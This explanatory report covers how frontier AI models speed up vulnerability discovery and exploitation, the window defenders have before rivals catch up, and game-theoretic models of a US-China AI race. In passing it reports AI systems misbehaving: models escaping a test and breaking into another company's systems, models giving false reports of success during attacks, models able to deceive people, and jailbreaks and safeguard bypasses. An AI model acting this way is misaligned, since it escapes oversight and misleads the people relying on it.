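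A zero-day is a software flaw that the maintainers don't know about. Once they publish a patch, it becomes an N-day, which is still dangerous on every machine without the patch. The patch even helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. This used to take experts weeks. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*).

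AI models speed up finding flaws, writing exploits, reverse-engineering patches and writing fixes. They help much less with installing the fixes, which Lohn called the hard part in his testimony to the congressional commission. Some machines cannot easily be restarted, and a bad patch can crash a computer.

### What the strongest models did in tests

Anthropic tested how well its models could exploit Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). These exploits worked against the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, not against the whole browser with its other defences.

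The same researchers ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while the two older models took full control of none. In a separate search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

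In independent tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack later used to test Kimi K3, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten, and in three of ten on a second simulated network built around industrial equipment.

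OpenAI's models have since broken into a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which the AI Security Institute built with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But a setup error gave the model a head start, nobody was defending the network, and the testers had switched off the model's safeguards.

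### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also found that several early comparisons of the two models used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which helps explain why some sceptics had seen little difference between them.

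The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the rise probably came from more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that the earlier tools had left little for Mythos Preview to find, though curl is only one program and an unusually well-checked one. Security expert Bruce Schneier went further in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejecting the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

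Epoch AI thought the model's main advantage for defenders was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. A model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves maintainers a lot of work investigating false reports.

A well-prepared defender can use AI to fix many more security bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview, an AI model, found 271 of them for a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. An attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over a user's computer.

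Mozilla's own work also contributed to the model's results. Mozilla had already built a system for testing and sorting AI-generated reports, and had used it with Opus 4.6 to find serious bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla's logs also showed the AI models it used repeatedly trying and failing to escape the browser's defences in one particular way, because engineers had already blocked that whole type of attack.

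Most projects have far fewer people. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Five months into the programme, Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached its public ledger and 202 of those were fixed, according to VulnCheck, a security company. These counts exclude repairs that Anthropic's partners made to their own products, and they lag because finders customarily wait 90 days before making a flaw public. But the share of listed flaws that were fixed had risen only from about 6% to 7%, so repairs were barely keeping pace with reports.

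### The defenders' window

The defenders' window is the time they have to spare before attackers get a comparable model:

window = lead − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

The Financial Times op-ed *China's own Mythos is coming* put the American lead at about seven months and called this the time available to secure all of the country's digital infrastructure. Whether that is enough time depends on the system. Any system that takes longer to secure than the lead lasts will still be unprotected when attackers catch up.

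Suppose a browser's defenders need 30 days to find a flaw and 30 days to write and test a fix. In the cases Xiao and colleagues studied, Firefox released fixes a median of 19 days after they appeared in its public code. Installation might take another 11 days, the point at which Microsoft's managed update service forces Windows computers to restart.

Industrial equipment is slower to fix because its owners often install patches only during planned maintenance. Schedules vary widely, but suppose the manufacturer needs 90 days to write, test and release a fix, and each plant stops for maintenance once a year. After the release, a plant would wait six months on average, and up to a year, to install the fix.

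| Step | Browser | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 days | 30 days |
| Write, test and release the fix | 49 days | 90 days |
| Install it | 11 days | 182 days on average |
| Total | 90 days | 302 days |
| Window with a 210-day lead | 120 days to spare | 92 days too late |

The fix for the industrial equipment is ready on day 120. By day 210, when attackers catch up, only about a quarter of the plants will have stopped for maintenance and installed it. With a 14-month lead, about four-fifths would have done so. The op-ed argued that tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 months or more, which would give every plant in this example time to install the fix. A longer lead therefore helps factories and power stations a great deal, but makes little difference to browser users.

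The lead may also matter less once a patch is public. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and it turned eight of them into working exploits, the first in under an hour. It also produced eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000. It could have finished all eight Windows exploits before Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed service, delivered the update to any device.

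Weaker models could do some of this too. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 exploited two of the Firefox flaws but none of the Windows ones. In the industrial example, attackers could study the patch from day 120, so a plant that was slow to install it might be in danger well before those attackers had a Mythos-class model. Defenders who publish thousands of patches without helping people install them could leave some systems worse off.

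The example follows one flaw, but a real program may have hundreds. Attackers and defenders can also search the same program with the same model and find different flaws, so even a browser maker that patches quickly always has more flaws to fix.

### The forecast of six to twelve months

POLITICO reported in early June 2026 that, by recent estimates, Beijing would gain access to a model comparable to Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber within six to 12 months. Anthropic had given the same range that week for developers in general, so POLITICO's figure may have come from Anthropic.

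Counting from the report, the forecast pointed to some time between December 2026 and June 2027. Chinese developers reached parts of Mythos's ability sooner:

| Ability | Chinese model | Evidence | Time since Mythos Preview was announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | GLM-5.2 | Security researchers found it on par in some scenarios | Over 2 months |
| Building exploits | A GLM model from Zhipu | An American developer reported in September that it was about as good as Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
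| Attacking a network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | British tests found it comparable to Mythos 5 | 6½ months |

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese model was on par with Anthropic in cybersecurity, as summarised in *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). The model still trailed American ones in other areas. In June, the Chinese security company 360 also announced a product it described as "China's version of Mythos" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*).

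The tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro are the strongest evidence because a government body ran it and Mythos 5 on the same new networks. On the first, a small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). There were too few attempts to show that the Chinese model is better, but the results make a large American advantage at this kind of attack unlikely. The networks again had no human defenders.

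China may still be behind in building exploits. Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits in its July tests, and Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing it, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported. Someone who downloads the weights might be able to train some of that ability back in, and Beijing could have asked Moonshot for the stronger version.

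GLM-5.3, another Chinese model that anyone can download, had a weaker result. It completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though it trailed the leading American models.

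The forecast was about right counting from Mythos Preview in April, and slightly too slow counting from June. But the forecast was about what Beijing would have. Because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, criminals and every other government got the model at the same time as the Chinese public.

The best American models have also improved. OpenAI's newest models broke into Zero Energy, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December the institute thought this gap had "broadly held". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027, which gives defenders a new deadline.

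### State hackers, criminals and defenders

The best-documented use of AI by Chinese state-linked hackers dates from 2025, before any Mythos-class model existed. Lohn told the commission that the attackers connected about twenty AI models, each with its own job. The models came from Anthropic, which reported that the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, though the models sometimes produced false reports of success.

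The attackers used ordinary tools, and AI helped mainly because it could keep trying. Organisations usually rely on several layers of defence, assuming that if an intruder gets past one, another will stop them. Lohn argued that this works less well against an AI system that constantly probes every layer for holes. In April he still considered the overall danger "more hypothetical than realized".

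State agencies already employ skilled hackers, so AI mostly lets them attack more targets. Criminals may gain more, because a model can supply expertise they lack. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish it.

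Both cases came to light because the attackers used a hosted model, so Anthropic could see their requests and close their accounts. A criminal who runs K3.1 Pro on rented chips leaves no such record with Moonshot. K3.1 Pro refused none of the British institute's hacking tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42 to run. From now on, the number of cases AI companies report will be a worse guide to how often people use AI for hacking.

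Victims cannot always tell either. The American Bar Association blamed "AI-powered malicious activity" for a website outage that had lasted ten days by early December. But to a victim, an attack by an AI system can look much like one by a person with good automated tools.

Among defenders, those who write their own software and can update it remotely gain the most. Mozilla can find a flaw, fix it and send the new version to users. A hospital that depends on a scanner's manufacturer can do none of this itself and may have to keep a vulnerable machine running because patients need it.

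China also has systems to defend. In September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against it (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chinese banks and power companies cannot get access to Mythos to check their systems, so K3.1 Pro is useful to them as well as to attackers.

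### When patching causes outages

Organisations can respond to faster attacks by installing patches faster, but this leaves less time to test them. Suppose that one patch in a thousand causes an outage. An organisation that installs 100 patches in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage. If it installs 500, the chance is about 39%.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, and officials and companies had no evidence that the outages were connected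 or that an attack had caused them.

If the NSA can disable its own systems this way, a small water company has reason to be cautious about patching. Organisations can lower the risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and keeping a way to undo it, but each precaution takes time that an attacker can use. They also need to know which patches are urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, yet Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them and fully exploited one rated unlikely.

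### Restricted access or wide access

Project Glasswing gives defenders a capability before others can get it, an approach that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls differential access. The results so far support doing this for a limited time. Mozilla and other partners repaired serious flaws while few attackers had a comparable model. If Anthropic had released the model generally in April, it could have withdrawn it later, but attackers would have kept any exploits they had already built with it.

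Wider access to Mythos Preview would have brought in many more defenders, but it would not have solved the main problem, which was that maintainers had too little time to deal with the flaws reported to them. Some open-source maintainers were so overwhelmed that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and thousands more people searching the same programs would have sent them even more. Lohn suggested that whoever reports a flaw should also supply a patch and do more of the testing. He also wanted the time allowed before a flaw is made public to depend on how many flaws a maintainer has to fix, since 90 days may be enough for three flaws but not for 300.

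Restricting the ability to build exploits is easier to justify than restricting the ability to find flaws. Older and cheaper models can already find many flaws, so blocking requests to find them mostly inconveniences honest users. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead in building exploits. Restricting that ability would also hurt defenders, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. Vetted testers could provide that proof for maintainers who don't have access, much as Anthropic's contractors already check its reports before it sends them.

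The use of AI to break encryption may need stricter limits, because replacing a broken method can mean changing every system that uses it. On 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. According to Martin, the decision followed reports that the NSA had pressed AI companies to curb such research. The block also stops honest cryptographers from using Claude to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

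Restricting a model loses most of its value once attackers can download an equally capable one. Mythos 5 has probably reached that point for attacks on company networks, so refusing it to a hospital's security team now does little to hold back a criminal who has K3.1 Pro. Restrictions on the newest OpenAI models can still delay attackers by some months. Anthropic and the government could review each restriction whenever a stronger open model appears, and give more defenders access as the reason for keeping them out disappears.

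## Why racing may erode safety

A developer with a competitor close behind has a reason to skip precautions, because testing takes time and safeguards take computing power. In its May 2026 essay on the American lead, Anthropic argued that if Chinese developers nearly caught up, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing. Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

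Critics reply that trying to keep China behind makes the rivalry more hostile, which could be just as dangerous. A simple mathematical model shows how the two effects trade off.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. The model uses three quantities:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI.
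- **Safety level**, *s*, is how much care a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI works safely if the team wins.
- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory. At 0 the team does not care who wins. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

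Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the trailing team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work safely with a probability of about *s* − Δ, and success would be worth 1. If the trailing team holds back, the leader wins. The leader's AI works safely with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the trailing team. The trailing team is therefore indifferent between overtaking and holding back when

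s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level *s* of Δ/*e*, because the trailing team would gain by overtaking if the leader took any more care. If Δ/*e* is greater than 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
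| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

Doubling the lead and halving the enmity have the same effect. Only the trailing team's enmity counts, because the leader cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged the risk over teams with random capabilities between 0 and µ. A high µ means capability matters a lot and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two tend to be closer in capability. If µ doubles to 2, the risk with two teams falls to 42%.

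The risk also rises when teams know more about capabilities. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the average risk falls from 67% to 50% for two teams and from 83% to 80% for five. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead chooses a moderate level of safety, while a leader that knows a rival is close behind may take almost no precautions.

### A longer lead or less hostility

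In this model, a policy reduces the risk only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity. Suppose the United States has a lead of 0.3 and China's enmity is 0.5, so the risk is 40%. If stricter chip controls raise the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 0.6, the risk falls to 33%. If they raise the lead to 0.4 but enmity to 0.8, the risk rises to 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing technology to build trust, but even friendly policies like this can increase the risk. If sharing halved enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 but cut the lead to 0.1, the risk would rise from 40% to 60%.

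Analysts can estimate the American lead, but nobody has a comparable measure of enmity. This makes it hard to settle the dispute between Anthropic, which wants a longer lead, and critics such as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding doubted that a large American lead would make AI safer. He argued that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if the two countries later wanted to use features built into chips to verify an agreement. He accepted that the controls might be justified anyway.

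Ding also cited the finding in *Racing to the precipice* that adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. This happens only when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and when capability matters much more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8. The finding also concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. The version of the model in which teams know each other's capabilities fits the United States and China better, since American models are on sale and Chinese developers publish many of their weights. In that version, a longer lead reduces the risk if enmity stays the same.

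Anthropic thinks a large lead would also help cooperation, because the United States could negotiate from a stronger position. It might, but a country far behind could suspect that a safety agreement was meant to keep it there.

### Where the model departs from reality

The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. When companies release new AI systems every few months, a company that cuts its testing short may win customers for a while, but its competitors can win them back. The assumption would be more realistic if AI soon took over most AI research, because a small lead might then grow into a lasting one.

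The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a developer in fifth place can publish an AI system with weak safeguards, and a longer American lead would not prevent that.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out a third assumption, that a disaster hurts all the teams equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes the opposite. In its model, careless developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but a disaster during the race wipes out only their own gains, which gives each developer a selfish reason to be careful. Real accidents can be of either kind. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days while its competitors kept theirs. A pandemic created with an AI model's help would hurt everyone.

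In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether the players race, because the risk lowers every player's payoff equally and so cancels out when a player decides whether to wait. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, a team that cuts corners makes a disaster more likely, so the fear of disaster restrains it. Which model is more realistic depends on whether developers think their own caution reduces the risk. A Chinese official who expects American companies to build dangerous AI anyway has little reason to restrain Chinese ones.

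Teams in the 2013 model choose how careful to be, but not how much of their computing power to spend on research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds that choice. A developer that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market, but it counts only its own share of the extra danger. In Gan's main example, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, and the risk of catastrophe over that period is 75%. If one rule limited research at all three, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. If they kept racing but each had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times as much as before, the risk would fall only to 54%.

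Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and then set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to go that fast. These figures are therefore not forecasts. If racing is much less dangerous than the scenario assumes, slowing down gains much less.

Gan also found that developers would slow down on their own if they all published their research findings at once, because none could get ahead. In the 2013 model, however, evenly matched teams are the most dangerous, because a team can still win a tied race by cutting its precautions. Real open releases are closer to the 2013 model, since developers publish late and keep some of their work private.

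### Safety policies that depend on competitors

People seem to take more risks when they are losing a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people in a simulated race choose unsafe development because of the level of risk, their attitude to risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A company could behave differently from people in an experiment because it has lawyers, a board and customers to consider.

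The clearest evidence from real companies is in their safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with one without an unconditional promise to pause.

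Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem": if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

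Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
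| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |

Anthropic makes no promise for when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation in which the 2013 model predicts the fewest precautions. In its policy, the company does say it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too.

One of the people who pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but conceded that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. The company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The new policy is stricter in some ways. Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It also aims to have outside experts review the reports, and will ask them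 to comment publicly.

A year earlier, OpenAI had made its policy depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company may change the requirements in its April 2025 framework if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

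Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from their pledges to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers, found that all four companies had weakened or dropped these pledges. Some made their new terms depend on what competitors do. None of the nine developers scored higher than a C+ overall.

Companies could be using competition as an excuse to escape promises that had become burdensome. Two weeks before its rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have triggered further requirements. But competition is part of this explanation too, because a company loses much less by pausing when nobody can overtake it.

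The evidence on testing is thinner. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews don't necessarily mean less testing, because OpenAI had also automated part of it. It is more worrying that, as OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, outside testers finished their work on a model only after OpenAI's staff had been using it widely for some time. If the tests had found a dangerous behaviour, it could already have occurred inside the company.

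### Chinese developers' safety practice

Chinese developers publish much less about safety than American ones. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In CAISI's tests, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had not published a safety framework.

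The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, evaluated 15 Chinese models from three companies in July 2025. It found serious risks in some tests but kept most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A foreign developer therefore can't check how careful a particular Chinese competitor is. This makes it hard for Anthropic's second promise to take effect, because the company would need strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model.

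Chinese law also requires some precautions that American developers take voluntarily or not at all. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The next year's reviewers criticized companies that leave everything to the regulator, describing this approach to highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

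These gaps are hard to blame on the race. Chinese developers had no stronger safety practices for competition to erode, and they have less compute to spend on testing. Their practices have also become somewhat more careful as their models have improved. CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. In the autumn, the newsletter reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and ByteDance had set up a safety department. Moonshot also curbed Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, though the model still refused no hacking tasks in the British tests.

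Nationality also does not reliably predict which companies get bad grades. The three that failed the 2026 index were China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. The three American developers with the best models had the three highest scores. This fits the experiment in which people took more risks when they fell behind, but the leaders may also score higher because they have more money for safety work and more dangerous models to test.

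### Signs of greater caution

Competition did not always make AI companies less careful in 2026. In June Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any of its earlier models, which annoyed paying customers who could have switched to OpenAI. In November it delayed training its next model.

OpenAI's pause in August is the most striking case because its main competitor, Anthropic, had just declined to pause. On 14 August Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days later OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

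OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much computing power and time safety measures can take. For every 100 units of computing power used to run the models it monitors, the company now uses about 20 more to monitor them. Staff are expected to stop the work if the monitoring system flags a serious problem and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 1 September the company rated Astra, the model that prompted these measures, as its first with a "critical" level of hacking ability. That rating required stronger safeguards before release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for a requirement that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

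OpenAI had already suffered from moving too fast. In July its models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. *To regulate or not* describes this situation, in which a careless developer suffers from its own mistake. OpenAI also risked losing more staff. Several senior safety staff had already left, including the head of safety systems, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

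Companies have other commercial reasons to be careful. A bank will not buy a model that might leak its customers' data. A serious failure can lead to a lawsuit or a government order, like the one Anthropic received in June. Careful companies can also influence their competitors. According to GovAI, 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first one, and the frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

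These incentives work best for failures that people notice quickly. A jailbreak or a break-in can cost a company money within days. But if a model has learned to hide its aims from its developers, the company may lose nothing until the model causes serious harm. Competition is therefore most likely to erode the slow, expensive research meant to find hidden problems like this.

### Rivalry at home and rivalry with China

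The race among American companies and the race between the two countries put pressure on different people. American developers worry most about each other, because they compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they disagreed about pausing in August. A company that falls two months behind just before a share sale could lose a lot of money, even if Chinese developers made no progress in that time.

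In the 2013 model, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is of its closest competitor. OpenAI's closest competitor is usually another American company, and a 24-month American lead over China would not change the distance between the two companies. A longer national lead would therefore not be enough by itself to make American companies more careful.

China matters more to the government's choices. Officials who fear losing to China may reject even rules that would slow every American company equally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. It warns that officials might one day accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

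So far, fear of falling behind China has not always stopped the United States from restricting its own AI models. In June the Chinese model GLM-5.2 appeared and impressed Silicon Valley while officials were still deciding how to let Fable 5 return, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The administration was keeping the most capable American model off the market just as a Chinese one seemed to be catching up. But that restriction lasted less than three weeks, and a rule that slowed American companies for a year would be a much harder test of the government's willingness to keep restrictions in place.

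A longer lead over China could improve safety indirectly, by making it politically easier to regulate all American developers at once. But the extra time would help only if the government or the companies used it to make AI safer, and the companies could instead use it to compete harder with each other.

### Talk of a race

Some critics think people help create the race by insisting there is one. The argument depends on how each country ranks the possible outcomes. In the table below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

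| A country's own choice | The other country is careful | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **If it most wants to win** | | |
| Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| **If it most wants to avoid disaster** | | |
| Be careful | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A country that most wants to win should race whatever the other does. If both countries most want to win, both race and end up worse off than if they had both been careful, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A country that most wants to avoid disaster should race only if it expects the other to race, so what leaders say about their plans can matter a great deal.

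Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the contest is not a prisoner's dilemma. They say that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race. If they are right, American officials who cite China to justify taking fewer precautions also give Chinese officials a reason to take fewer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder.

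Exaggerating a competitor's progress can be dangerous even if both countries would race anyway. Suppose again that the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader should choose a safety level of 0.6. If it believes alarming reports that its lead is only 0.1, it will choose 0.2, doubling the risk of disaster from 40% to 80%. Underestimating a competitor is dangerous too. If the leader thinks it is ahead by 0.4, it will choose a safety level of 0.8. The trailing team will then overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.5, raising the risk to a little over 50%. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag ranged from five weeks to six months, so mistakes of this size are quite possible.

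In ChinAI, Ding accused Anthropic of using a sense of emergency for its own purposes. In January 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and in a May 2026 essay the company expected it in 2028. Ding's research found that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change economies and armies. If AI spreads as slowly, a lead of a few months is worth little, and neither country has much reason to cut corners on safety to gain one.

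The history of electricity may be a poor guide to some uses of AI. Hackers can use a better model without the rebuilding that factories needed to use electricity, and the ability to attack company networks spread from a restricted American model to a free Chinese one in under seven months. Ding's argument is stronger for armies and whole economies, which have to retrain people and replace equipment.

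Talk of a race also explains only part of the competition. Even if nobody in Washington or Beijing mentioned a race, Moonshot and Alibaba would want better models so they could win customers from each other.

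## Slowing down without falling behind

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down to make its models safer and stay ahead, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, it could spend three months testing and securing its models and still be four months ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believed an extra year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

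Amodei calls his approach "pacing". Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He worried about how much AI had begun to speed up AI research, and about the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of models that behaved just as badly could hijack computers across the internet.

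### What six weeks buys

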